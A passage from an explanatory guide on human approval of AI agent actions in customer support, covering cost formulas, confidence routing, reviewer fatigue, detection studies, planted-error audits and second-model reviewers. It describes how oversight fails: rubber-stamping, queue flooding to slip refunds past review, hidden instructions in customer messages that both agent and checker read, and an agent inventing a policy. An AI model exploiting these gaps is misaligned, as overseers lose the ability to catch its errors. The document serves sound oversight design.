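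Vulnerability is hard to use as a criterion because so many customers could qualify. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI*, a consultancy's advice to UK financial firms, suggests passing customers to a person when they show emotional stress or signs of vulnerability. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, which the trade body commissioned. In that survey, 59% had at least one of the four drivers of vulnerability that the UK's financial regulator recognises: limited capability, little financial resilience, a health condition, or an adverse event such as bereavement. If the shop's customers are similar, holding every reply to a vulnerable customer would mean holding more than half of all replies.

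Holding an action for approval can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A customer who needs a $120 refund to pay Friday's rent is harmed if the shop wrongly refuses it or if it waits for approval until Monday. The owner could let the agent pay such refunds at once and hold only the refusals.

When Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, introduced an agent for internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer approves the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports savings on software licences but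 no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the sorting worked.

### A cost test

The owner can compare what a review saves with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong one goes out. Without a review, the shop expects to lose p × L on each proposal. If the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong ones, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, which saves p × d × L. The review costs *c* in labor, and the delay costs *w*. Holding an action therefore pays when:

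p × d × L > c + w

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They are based on the assumptions that the reviewer catches 60% of errors, delay costs nothing, and labor costs $30 an hour.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss | Review time | Expected saving | Cost of review | Worth holding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a delivery | 2% | $15 | 45 seconds | $0.18 | $0.375 | No |
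| $120 refund | 2% | $120 | 2 minutes | $1.44 | $1.00 | Yes |
| Email to 20,000 subscribers | 1% | $5,000 | 20 minutes | $30 | $10 | Yes |

The conclusions about the delivery message and the email are fairly secure. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $0.30 on each delivery message, which is less than her time costs. The email is worth holding as long as she catches more than 20% of errors.

The margin is much narrower for the refund. If the detection rate falls to 40%, the expected saving drops to $0.96, less than the $1.00 review costs. Even at the original 60%, the review loses money if the wait costs the shop more than $0.44 in goodwill. An approval rule that saves money with an attentive reviewer can therefore lose it when the reviewer is tired, and the shop would have to measure its own detection rate to know whether the rule is worthwhile.

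The test also gives a dollar limit above which to hold refunds for approval. With a 2% error rate and a two-minute review, holding a refund is worthwhile when the loss from a mistake is above about $83, close to the $100 in Intercom's example. But the error rate matters as much as the amount. If 0.5% of the agent's proposals are wrong when an unworn pair comes back within 30 days, the limit for those refunds rises to about $333. If 10% are wrong when a customer asks for an exception, the limit for exceptions falls to about $17.

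This test also changes how the shop should treat the promise about the sandals. If one in ten such promises is a mistake and each mistake costs $90, a review saves $5.40 on average and costs well under a dollar. The shop should hold the reply, as long as its software can tell a promise from an ordinary answer.

### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide a rare, very large loss. Perhaps one delivery answer in 10,000 contains a careless sentence about a customer's injury that costs the shop $20,000. That adds $2 to the expected loss on every answer, and a reviewer who catches 60% of these errors would save $1.20 per answer, enough to justify holding every delivery answer. But a shop with 60 messages a day takes more than five months to send 10,000, so the risk may never show up in its records. And if the shop has only $15,000 in the bank, the loss would close it, which the $2 average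 doesn't reflect. The owner would do better to hold every message that mentions an injury, whatever the formula gives.

The formula also treats each error as separate, whereas agents tend to repeat theirs. An agent with an outdated returns policy could give 200 customers the same wrong answer, at $15 each. Catching the error at the first reply could save almost $3,000. The owner doesn't have to read all 200 replies to find it. If she has a 60% chance of noticing the error in any one reply, she has only about a 1% chance of missing it in five. This assumes that her chance of noticing it in one reply doesn't depend on whether she missed it in another. If she has forgotten that the policy changed, she will miss the error every time.

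The CMA recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges, but it doesn't call for approval of each refund or reply. Regular review suits repeated errors. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent sometimes overlooks an extended returns policy, which a reviewer could spot in a sample and fix for everyone. Sampling can't prevent an error in the discount email, because all 20,000 copies go out together.

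Finally, the formula leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting a correct refund or "fixing" a sentence that was right. If she rejects 1% of the correct refund proposals and each mistake costs the shop $50, the average loss is $0.49 per review. This reduces the net saving on the $120 refund from $1.44 to $0.95, so holding it no longer pays, even with a 60% detection rate.

### Routing by confidence

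An agent that could tell which refunds are hard to judge would need to ask about fewer of them. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for doing this in pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories. The system picks the most probable category, but if even that one isn't probable enough, it uses the reject option, which means it gives no answer and leaves the case to a person or a slower method.

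The threshold depends on the cost of declining. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) restate the rule that a system should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident, where *c* is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. For the shoe shop, a $1 review is about 0.8% of a $120 error, so the agent should pay a refund without approval only when it is at least 99.2% confident.

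That figure assumes the reviewer catches every error, so that passing on the refund costs only $1. If she catches only 60% of errors, a review is worth less and the threshold drops to 98.6%. This is the same cost test, with the chance of error estimated separately for each refund.

Mozannar and Sontag studied a more general problem, called learning to defer, in which the person also makes mistakes. Their method trains a function that gives answers together with one that assigns each case to the model or the person. To make as few mistakes as possible, the model should defer only when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case.

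The agent might be 90% likely to judge a scuffed sole correctly, while the owner, who can examine the returned shoe, is 97% likely to. The agent should leave that decision to her. If the agent is also 90% likely to get a Portuguese reply right, but the owner hardly reads Portuguese, sending her the reply for approval could make it worse. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat the two cases alike.

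In Mozannar and Sontag's setup, though, the person answers instead of the model, but the shop's owner sees the agent's draft first and may judge a scuffed sole less accurately when "full refund" is already filled in.

Confidence routing works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 98% of proposals scored at 98% are correct. Suppose the agent scores its refunds at 99% but gets only 95% of them right. A threshold of 98.6% would let them all through without review, although a $1 review would save the shop $3.60 on average.

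A common way to get a confidence score is to have the model generate several answers and count how many agree. But a model that has misread the returns policy may give the same wrong answer ten times. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the system learn from experts' reviews how agreement relates to accuracy.

The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If it wrongly classifies high-scoring answers as safe, it stops sending them for review and never gets the feedback needed to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' method starts with a pessimistic estimate for each confidence level, so it sends more answers for review until it has enough evidence. A small shop could get some of the same benefit by checking a few high-scoring replies at random each week.

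### When the reviewer falls behind

A routing rule can send a person more work than she can do. Suppose one reviewer in a large support team handles 60 items an hour. A standard model of queues, called M/M/1, gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review, in hours:

average time = 1 ÷ (60 − arrivals per hour)

With 45 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 1/15 of an hour, or 4 minutes. With 57, it is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The reviewer gets about a quarter more work, and customers wait five times as long. At 60 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

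The model assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution with an average of one minute. A single reviewer takes the items in order without a break, and each item stays in the queue until she gets to it. The results are long-run averages. Real teams will often do worse, since reviewers go home at night and messages arrive in bursts, for example after an email with a broken discount code.

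Each held item also delays the ones behind it. In this model, one more item adds 16 minutes to everyone's combined time when 45 items arrive an hour, and 400 minutes when 57 do. If each minute costs the company one cent in goodwill, the cost of delay *w* rises from $0.16 to $4.00. The $120 refund, with its margin of $0.44, is worth holding at 45 arrivals an hour but not at 57.

So the best threshold depends on the length of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024) made this argument about social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook, for example, reported about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. With fixed thresholds, posts pile up at busy times, while at quiet times reviewers could take cases that the software decides alone. Lykouris and Weng's method sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed outweighs the delay its review would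 cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, the method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

Saketos and colleagues apply the same idea to answers from language models. Their system answers by itself at lower confidence when the backlog is long. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, and taking the queue into account mattered only when reviews fell behind. But they assume that the expert is always right, which makes reviews look more valuable than they would be with a 60% detection rate. Researchers began to include limits on reviewers' time fairly recently. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most earlier methods either had no such limits or used a different kind, such as a total budget.

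If the threshold for holding an action moves with the queue, a fraudster could flood the queue so that a refund request goes through without review. Actions that could cause large losses should stay on hold however long the queue gets. It is safer to start by releasing the items that are never worth reviewing. If 30 of the 57 hourly arrivals are routine delivery answers, releasing them cuts the average time on hold from 20 minutes to less than 2.

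Reviewers can also keep up by reading faster, which may be worse than a long queue because it is harder to notice. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), proper review is possible only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, some items get no review or each gets a shallower one, and the detection rate falls.

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 proposals a week, of which 2% are wrong, and catches 60% of the errors. It stops 12 and misses 8. If the volume doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they stop 16 and miss 24. A manager who sees only the caught errors might think the reviewers were doing slightly better, even though three times as many errors now reach customers.

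### The case for approving everything

Some companies reject this kind of selection for anything a customer will see. Ongage's *The Approval Gate*, an email marketing company's account of its own AI assistant, argues that a person should explicitly approve every send, however confident the model is. Its reasons are that an email can't be recalled, a bad one can damage a company's reputation for months, and a review takes seconds. In Ongage's view, better models don't remove the need for approval, because the emails they send can't be recalled either.

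The cost test leads to the same rule for bulk email, though for slightly different reasons. A better model makes errors less likely and review less valuable, but in the example above, the chance of error would have to fall from 1% to about 0.3% before a 20-minute review stopped being worthwhile. The claim that approval takes seconds is less convincing, because checking the recipients, links and offer terms takes much longer. Someone who approves an email after five seconds has probably read little more than the subject line.

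Irreversibility is also too broad a reason to hold an action for approval, because it applies to every sent message, including a reply about a late parcel. A company that sends 1,000 delivery answers a day would need 12.5 hours of labor to review them at 45 seconds each. By the earlier figures, that review would cost $375 and prevent $180 of losses.

The greater harm may be to the review of other items. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless delivery answers in a row is likely to read the next refund less carefully, and for refunds, a drop from 60% to 40% changes the answer. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale and warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get too many requests. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change proposals and how quickly they respond, since few changes and fast responses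 may be signs of rubber-stamping.

Still, holding every message for approval has an advantage over any selection rule, because nobody has to predict which messages will be dangerous. Cursor's invented policy, for example, came in an answer to a routine question. For the shoe shop, reading all 60 replies a day takes about an hour and costs about $30. The owner may well find that worthwhile while the agent is new and she doesn't yet know what mistakes it makes. To get the same protection, a company with thousands of replies a day would have to hire enough people to read them, as well as add an approval button.

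## How well people catch errors in AI drafts

Holding a $120 refund for approval can save more than it costs if the reviewer catches 60% of wrong proposals, but not if she catches 40%. Two experiments measured something close to this detection rate, and both found it was below 40%. Doctors reviewing drafted replies to patients caught about a third of the faulty ones, and software testers approving an agent's commands caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones.

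### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the doctors' experiment, published as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages in a simulation, each with an AI-generated reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained significant errors.

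Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, including four with errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged.

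Those figures also show that people can edit a draft without catching its errors. If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, at least four must have edited it without fixing the error. A support manager who treats edits as evidence of careful review would miss such cases.

The doctors noticed little wrong with the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. So asking reviewers whether drafts are good seems a poor way to judge their quality.

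The task is close to full review in customer support. The doctors also had years of training in their subject, so hiring knowledgeable reviewers doesn't solve the problem by itself.

The one-third figure is less likely to hold in other settings. It comes from 20 doctors and four errors, which gives only 80 opportunities to catch an error, so chance alone could move the result by ten percentage points either way. No patient was at risk, so the doctors may have been less careful than they are at work. Two of the errors were dangers that the draft left out, which are harder to spot than a refund that doesn't match the order record. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the doctors had much more reason to expect errors than reviewers at a shop whose agent is wrong 2% of the time.

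Some doctors would probably have missed the sick child when writing their own reply, but the experiment doesn't show how many, because all the doctors in it worked with drafts.

Clinics that use such drafts with real patients have found that reviewing takes up much of the time saved on writing. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which clinicians replied about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster with a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that time savings in live pilots were inconsistent and that clinicians nearly always had to edit before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study, which found that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can add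 to doctors' editing.

Unused drafts also waste time. Staff at one large New York health system used 19.4% of the AI drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI also drafted replies to messages that needed none, and 80% of all messages got no response.

A support worker who saves 20 seconds with each draft but spends 30 seconds checking it against the order record is slower than she was without the drafts. A manager who introduced them to save time will be tempted to skip the check.

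### Suggested replies in customer support

The best-known study of AI assistance in support is *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, published in 2025 but based on a much older assistant. A company gave the assistant to its support workers in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). In the published version, workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most skilled gained little or nothing.

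Average service quality didn't measurably change as speed increased. That is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how well workers catch errors, because a worker can close a case quickly by sending a wrong answer, and the customer may never find out that it was wrong.

A newer experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, is closer to the shoe shop's work because it covered returns, refunds, exchanges and delivery problems. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The worker could send the suggested text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

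Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the share who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers, so a worker who couldn't authorise a refund before still couldn't.

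Workers used the suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. When they used one, they sent it unedited about four times out of five. Unedited use grew over the four weeks, while edited use stayed flat. Workers may have learned which suggestions were good, or they may have stopped reading closely.

Ni and colleagues provide limited evidence on how well workers catch errors. They checked whether the problem in each suggestion matched the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Among the workers with the lowest previous ratings, 40.4% adopted a suggestion when it matched and 37.0% when it didn't. Among the highest rated, the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Workers took six to eight seconds on average to decide.

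Ni and colleagues read this as evidence that workers chose selectively. The workers did, but only slightly, since they adopted mismatched suggestions almost as often as matching ones. Seven seconds is enough to read two lines but not to look up an order. A mismatch isn't always an error, though, because a customer may ask about a delivery and turn out to want a refund. The comparison may also make the workers look more selective than they were, since someone who adopts the assistant's diagnosis will probably record the same category afterwards.

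The effect varied widely around this average. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of workers but lowered them by 0.28 points among the highest-rated fifth, where slightly more customers also came back with the same problem. The size of these changes calls for some caution, because workers with unusually good ratings one month tend to score lower the next, whatever tools they have.

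Ni and colleagues think the assistant caused the decline among the best workers by disrupting their routine. Workers handled two or three chats at once, and the best ones began to spend longer away from each chat after using a suggestion. Careless approval doesn't seem to explain the decline, since these workers used the suggestions least. A reviewer can therefore do worse even with good drafts if they change how she divides her attention.

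Customers also sent fewer pictures when the worker used the assistant. Ni and colleagues rightly count this as less effort for the customer. But the shoe shop's owner noticed the scuffed soles in a customer's photo, and if a quick, confident first reply makes customers less likely to send photos, she has less evidence to check the refund against.

### Making ads with an agent

Unlike most marketing experiments, the one Ju and Aral (2025) report in *Collaborating with AI Agents* included running the finished ads. They recruited 2,234 people online and randomly assigned each to work with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose and generate images, and chat with its partner, but only a person could submit an ad, so every finished ad passed through something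 like an approval step.

People working with the agent submitted 50% more ads each than people working with another person. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages, so they spent less time writing and more time telling the agent what to write. Independent raters scored the text of their ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the images 0.14 points lower.

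About 2,000 of the ads then ran on X, where they were shown 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. Ju and Aral found no significant difference between the two groups in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. Their estimate for clicks is fairly precise, with a range from about 6% fewer clicks for the ads made with the agent to about 4% more.

More ads of similar performance are a gain for a shop that pays for marketing labour. But Ju and Aral made their comparison with pairs of people and had no group of people working alone, so the shoe shop's owner, who has no colleague to write ads with, can't tell from this how much an agent would help her.

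The experiment also didn't count false claims, so it's unclear whether people edited less because the text needed fewer changes or because they read it less carefully. Trust in the agent seems to have grown as people worked. In the minutes after someone praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, while praise between two people had no such effect.

The ads made with the agent were also more alike. Each person submitting ads saw only their own, so they could hardly have noticed. A shop that approves ads one at a time would have the same trouble noticing, so it should occasionally look at a month's ads side by side.

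### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve something wrong, such as a full refund for worn shoes, which researchers call an error of commission. It can also lead the reviewer to overlook something the draft left out, such as a customer's remark that the shoes injured her, which they call an error of omission. The doctors made both kinds of error when they passed on outdated vaccination advice and failed to add warnings that the drafts lacked.

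The two errors have somewhat different causes. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people perform simulated flight tasks with a computer aid. They traced omissions to lapses of attention, and commissions to ignoring other available information, combined with a belief that the aid's judgment was better than one's own.

Even a diligent reviewer can start to check less carefully. If 2% of an agent's refunds are wrong and a proper check takes 30 seconds, she spends an average of 25 minutes checking 50 refunds for each wrong one. The other 49 checks find nothing wrong, which makes checking seem unnecessary. When she misses an error, she often doesn't learn of it, because customers seldom complain about getting too much money back.

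Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Ni and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment with recruiters in which Dell'Acqua found that workers often reduce their effort as AI tools improve. Fewer errors may still reach customers, because better agents make fewer of them.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) found a similar pattern across 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better and had less work as long as the automation worked. When it failed, they did worse than people with less automation and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action. An AI agent that writes a finished draft with "$120 refund" filled in has selected an action, while one that lists the order's details and the matching policy has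 only analysed information.

Most of those experiments involved control tasks, not office work, and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about how well such models predict behaviour in complex systems apply here too. For the shoe shop, the finding is best treated as a reason to test lighter help on difficult refunds, with the agent gathering the facts and the owner picking the outcome.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks more broadly at how people perform with AI, combining 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide something, while the combination tended to gain in tasks where they created something, such as text. Adding AI helped when the person was the stronger of the two, but adding a person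 hurt when the AI was stronger.

A reviewer can lower the quality of an agent's decisions because she also rejects correct ones. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct proposals that she wrongly rejects or spoils. Her review then makes the decisions more accurate only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose 5% of the agent's refund decisions are wrong and the owner catches a third of them, as the doctors did. Her review corrects about 1.7 decisions in every hundred. If she also wrongly changes 4% of the 95 correct ones, she adds 3.8 new errors, and accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. Her review raises accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1.8% of the correct decisions.

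The size of a mistake matters as well as overall accuracy, since stopping one $1,200 mistake may justify wrongly delaying several small refunds. The meta-analysis undercuts the assumption that a person plus an agent must be safer than either one alone, but it doesn't show that approval steps are useless, because most of its experiments didn't involve an agent about to send or pay something.

### What an approval rate can and can't show

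Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

Anthropic links the high rate to approval fatigue, which IMDA calls alert fatigue. That is plausible, and users' settings support it, since 62% had at some time switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. But a rate of 97% could also mean that 97% of the requests were fine, and Anthropic notes that most are probably routine.

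The table shows three imaginary teams that each review 1,000 refund proposals and approve 970.

| | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Unreliable agent, careless reviewers | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 | 15% |
| Reliable agent, reviewers who reject at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 | 3% |

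A manager who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell these teams apart. If she also knows how often the agent is wrong, for example from a later audit, she can calculate the highest detection rate her reviewers could have had by dividing the share of proposals they rejected by the share that were wrong. If the team rejected 3% of the agent's proposals and the audit finds that 10% were wrong, its reviewers caught at most 30% of the errors.

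The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern choices users have opinions about. This fits the design of Anthropic's campaign workflow for small businesses, in which the owner answers questions about the offer and the audience before the workflow produces anything. A high rejection rate doesn't prove good checking either, since people may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

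To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on a coding task in a test environment, the software replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

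Anthropic published the result in an announcement that it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. The drop over a session is harder to interpret, because the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

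A support worker who approves refunds all day might do better than 13.6%, because she knows her shop and reads ordinary sentences rather than computer commands. But she faces the same kind of repetition, and a manager couldn't tell from her acceptance rate whether she had started approving refunds without reading them carefully.

### Planting errors to measure detection

A company can measure its own detection rate as both experiments did, by putting known errors among the real proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security software similarly shows screeners images of weapons that aren't in the bag.

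The planted error must never reach a customer. In the test of Claude Code, the software changed only the text that people saw, so nothing ran when someone approved the dangerous command. A shop's software could likewise show the owner a refund of $210 instead of $120, record her answer, tell her about the test, and then show her the real request.

Planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. An extra zero is easy to plant and fairly easy to notice, so a team that catches every extra zero may still miss an outdated returns policy. The best source of planted errors is a record of the agent's past mistakes, including those that customers reported.

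A useful estimate also requires more planted errors than one might expect. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Holding the $120 refund is worthwhile at some rates in that range but not at others. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

A team that reviews 1,000 proposals a week could plant 20 errors a week and reach a hundred in five weeks. At two minutes each, these take 40 minutes of labour a week. The shoe shop's owner, with three held refunds a day, can't realistically do the same. If her software planted one error a week, she would need almost two years to reach a hundred. She can still notice if she misses several in a row.

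Two reviewers can also estimate the detection rate without planted errors. Suppose they check the same batch of proposals separately. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The first reviewer caught six of the second reviewer's 10, so her detection rate is about 60%, and the batch probably holds about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors. This works only if the two miss errors independently. Both are likely to miss the hard ones, so the method tends to overestimate the detection rate.

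Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since they know that some proposals are wrong, but it can just as easily make them resentful. A company should tell its staff that it plants errors, and it would be wise to use the results to change the workload or the screen rather than to punish someone for one miss.

### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer proposals. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, though it is only a correlation. Sending fewer proposals also saves reviewing time, as long as the company skips review only for proposals that weren't worth holding.

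Showing the source of a draft helps reviewers catch errors that they can look up. A date next to the vaccination guidance might have alerted the doctors that it was old. Showing a source wouldn't have helped with the sick child, because no document contradicted the draft. The reviewer needs the record itself, such as the order or the policy, because an explanation written by the AI may let more errors through. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Opening and reading a record could take 20 to 30 seconds, or 20 to 30 minutes a day for 60 replies.

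Highlighting changes suits items that someone has already approved. If an agent rewrites a line in a scheduled post, marking the new line lets the owner check it in seconds without rereading the rest. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for customer messages, and a reviewer who looks only at the marked line won't notice if it now contradicts the next one. A first draft has no earlier version to compare it with, but software could still mark the amounts, dates and promises.

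Asking reviewers for a reason is meant to make them feel responsible for the decision. Skitka and colleagues found that people in the flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But a box on a form is a rather weak kind of accountability, and after a busy week reviewers will probably write "ok" in it every time.

Many approval screens ask for a reason only when the reviewer rejects a draft. Rejecting then means writing a sentence instead of clicking once, which gives a hurried reviewer one more reason to approve. A fairer design asks for a few words whether the reviewer approves or rejects, which takes perhaps ten seconds. It asks only when the explanation will be useful later, such as for exceptions to the returns policy.

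Having reviewers form their own view first has the best experimental support of these changes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to replace ingredients in meals with lower-carbohydrate ones, helped by an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with explanations alone, but didn't eliminate it. The designs that helped most were also the least popular, which is a problem for a company whose software lets reviewers turn such a feature off.

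In customer support, this remedy conflicts with the purpose of a draft, because a worker who has to write her own reply before she sees the agent's saves no work. But she can commit to a decision without writing anything. Before the refund draft appears, the screen could show the customer's message, the photo and the order record, and ask her to choose between a full refund, a partial refund and a refusal. She then checks the wording if the draft matches her choice, or looks into the disagreement if it doesn't.

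This might add 30 seconds to each refund, since she has to read the order before she sees an answer. That adds up to a minute and a half a day for the shoe shop's three held refunds, but it would take half an hour for 60 ordinary replies, which is more time than the drafts are likely to save.

The owner can do the same with the discount email by writing down, before she opens the draft, who the offer is for, how large the discount is and when it ends. If she wrote Sunday and the code expires on Saturday, she has a good chance of noticing the difference before the email goes out.

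## When to let the agent act without approval

After approving 300 refunds in a row without finding a mistake, the shoe shop's owner may wonder whether she still needs to check each one. Products now let an administrator pre-approve a type of action, a second AI model review the agent's work, or a workflow run unattended once the owner trusts it.

### Pre-approved actions

In February, Zendesk (2026) announced that administrators could mark any custom action or action flow as pre-approved. Auto assist then runs it without asking a support worker. A custom action reads or changes data in another system, such as a shop's order database. An action flow runs a series of steps, so marking it as pre-approved covers all of them, and presumably any step someone adds later.

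Zendesk recommends pre-approving actions that only read data, such as checking a parcel's status, because auto assist can repeat them without changing anything. It also suggests pre-approving actions that workers nearly always accept. Actions that write data, such as refunds, should stay with a worker.

This advice contradicts itself when workers accept 99% of proposed refunds. The rule about refunds should take precedence, at least until the company has measured how often its reviewers catch planted errors.

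Even reading data carries some risk. Zendesk warns that the connection behind a custom action may have wider access than the support worker or the customer. A draft based on a lookup could therefore include information that neither of them should see, and the worker might not realise it's confidential.

Auto assist may also run a pre-approved action earlier or later than the procedure specifies, or when the action's conditions haven't been met. Suppose the shop's returns procedure first checks that the warehouse has the shoes and then issues store credit, with both steps pre-approved. If a customer's first message asks for store credit, auto assist could issue it before the warehouse has received the shoes. The shop can prevent this by having the order system reject credit for any return it hasn't recorded.

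Auto assist logs each pre-approved action in the ticket, which helps a worker correct mistakes afterwards. By then, though, a customer may have spent a credit issued in error.

*Understand and manage AI-suggested actions*, from Cisco's communications software Webex, gives the example of an assistant that updates a customer's contact details after she confirms them aloud, without the support worker's approval. Zendesk's advice would instead leave this update to a person, because it changes data. Even changing an email address carries a risk, because the next password reset could go to a stranger if the caller isn't the account's owner.

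### A second model as reviewer

In Customer.io's automatic mode, a separate model approves changes in place of the owner. According to *Ask the agent*, it checks whether each change to live data matches what the user intended, approves the changes that match and holds back the others. The agent can also send live messages by itself in this mode, so the sandal email could reach 20,000 people before anyone at the shop has read it.

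A second model can review the agent's actions without becoming less careful after 50 requests, as people seemed to in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. It can also compare every change with the owner's request, which a busy owner won't do. If she asked for a new subject line and the agent also widened the audience, the second model has a good chance of catching the extra change.

The check is much weaker when both models make the same mistake. Suppose the owner wants to email people who haven't bought anything since May, and the agent uses a field called `last_order` that also counts returned orders. The second model is given a request about purchases and a rule about orders, and may well approve the rule. Both models can also have learned the same error from their training data, or read the same customer message containing a hidden instruction. If the owner typed 25% when she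 meant 15%, the wrong discount still matches her request.

Shared mistakes can cancel most of the benefit. Say the agent gets 2% of changes wrong and the second model misses 10% of wrong changes. If the two err independently, 0.2% of changes are wrong and get through, or 20 in 10,000. If half of the agent's errors are ones that the second model always misses, the figure is 1.1%, or 110 in 10,000:

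(1% × 100%) + (1% × 10%) = 1.1%

A second model from another company may reduce the errors that come from training, but it doesn't supply missing facts. It should read the order record and the returns policy directly, not the agent's summary of them. Ordinary code is better for checking amounts and dates because it compares two numbers the same way every time.

If the owner chooses automatic mode, new conversations also start in it, but old conversations she reopens start in "Ask" mode. If she switches to automatic mode for one tedious job on Monday, she could still be in it when she starts the discount email on Thursday.

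### What a clean trial proves

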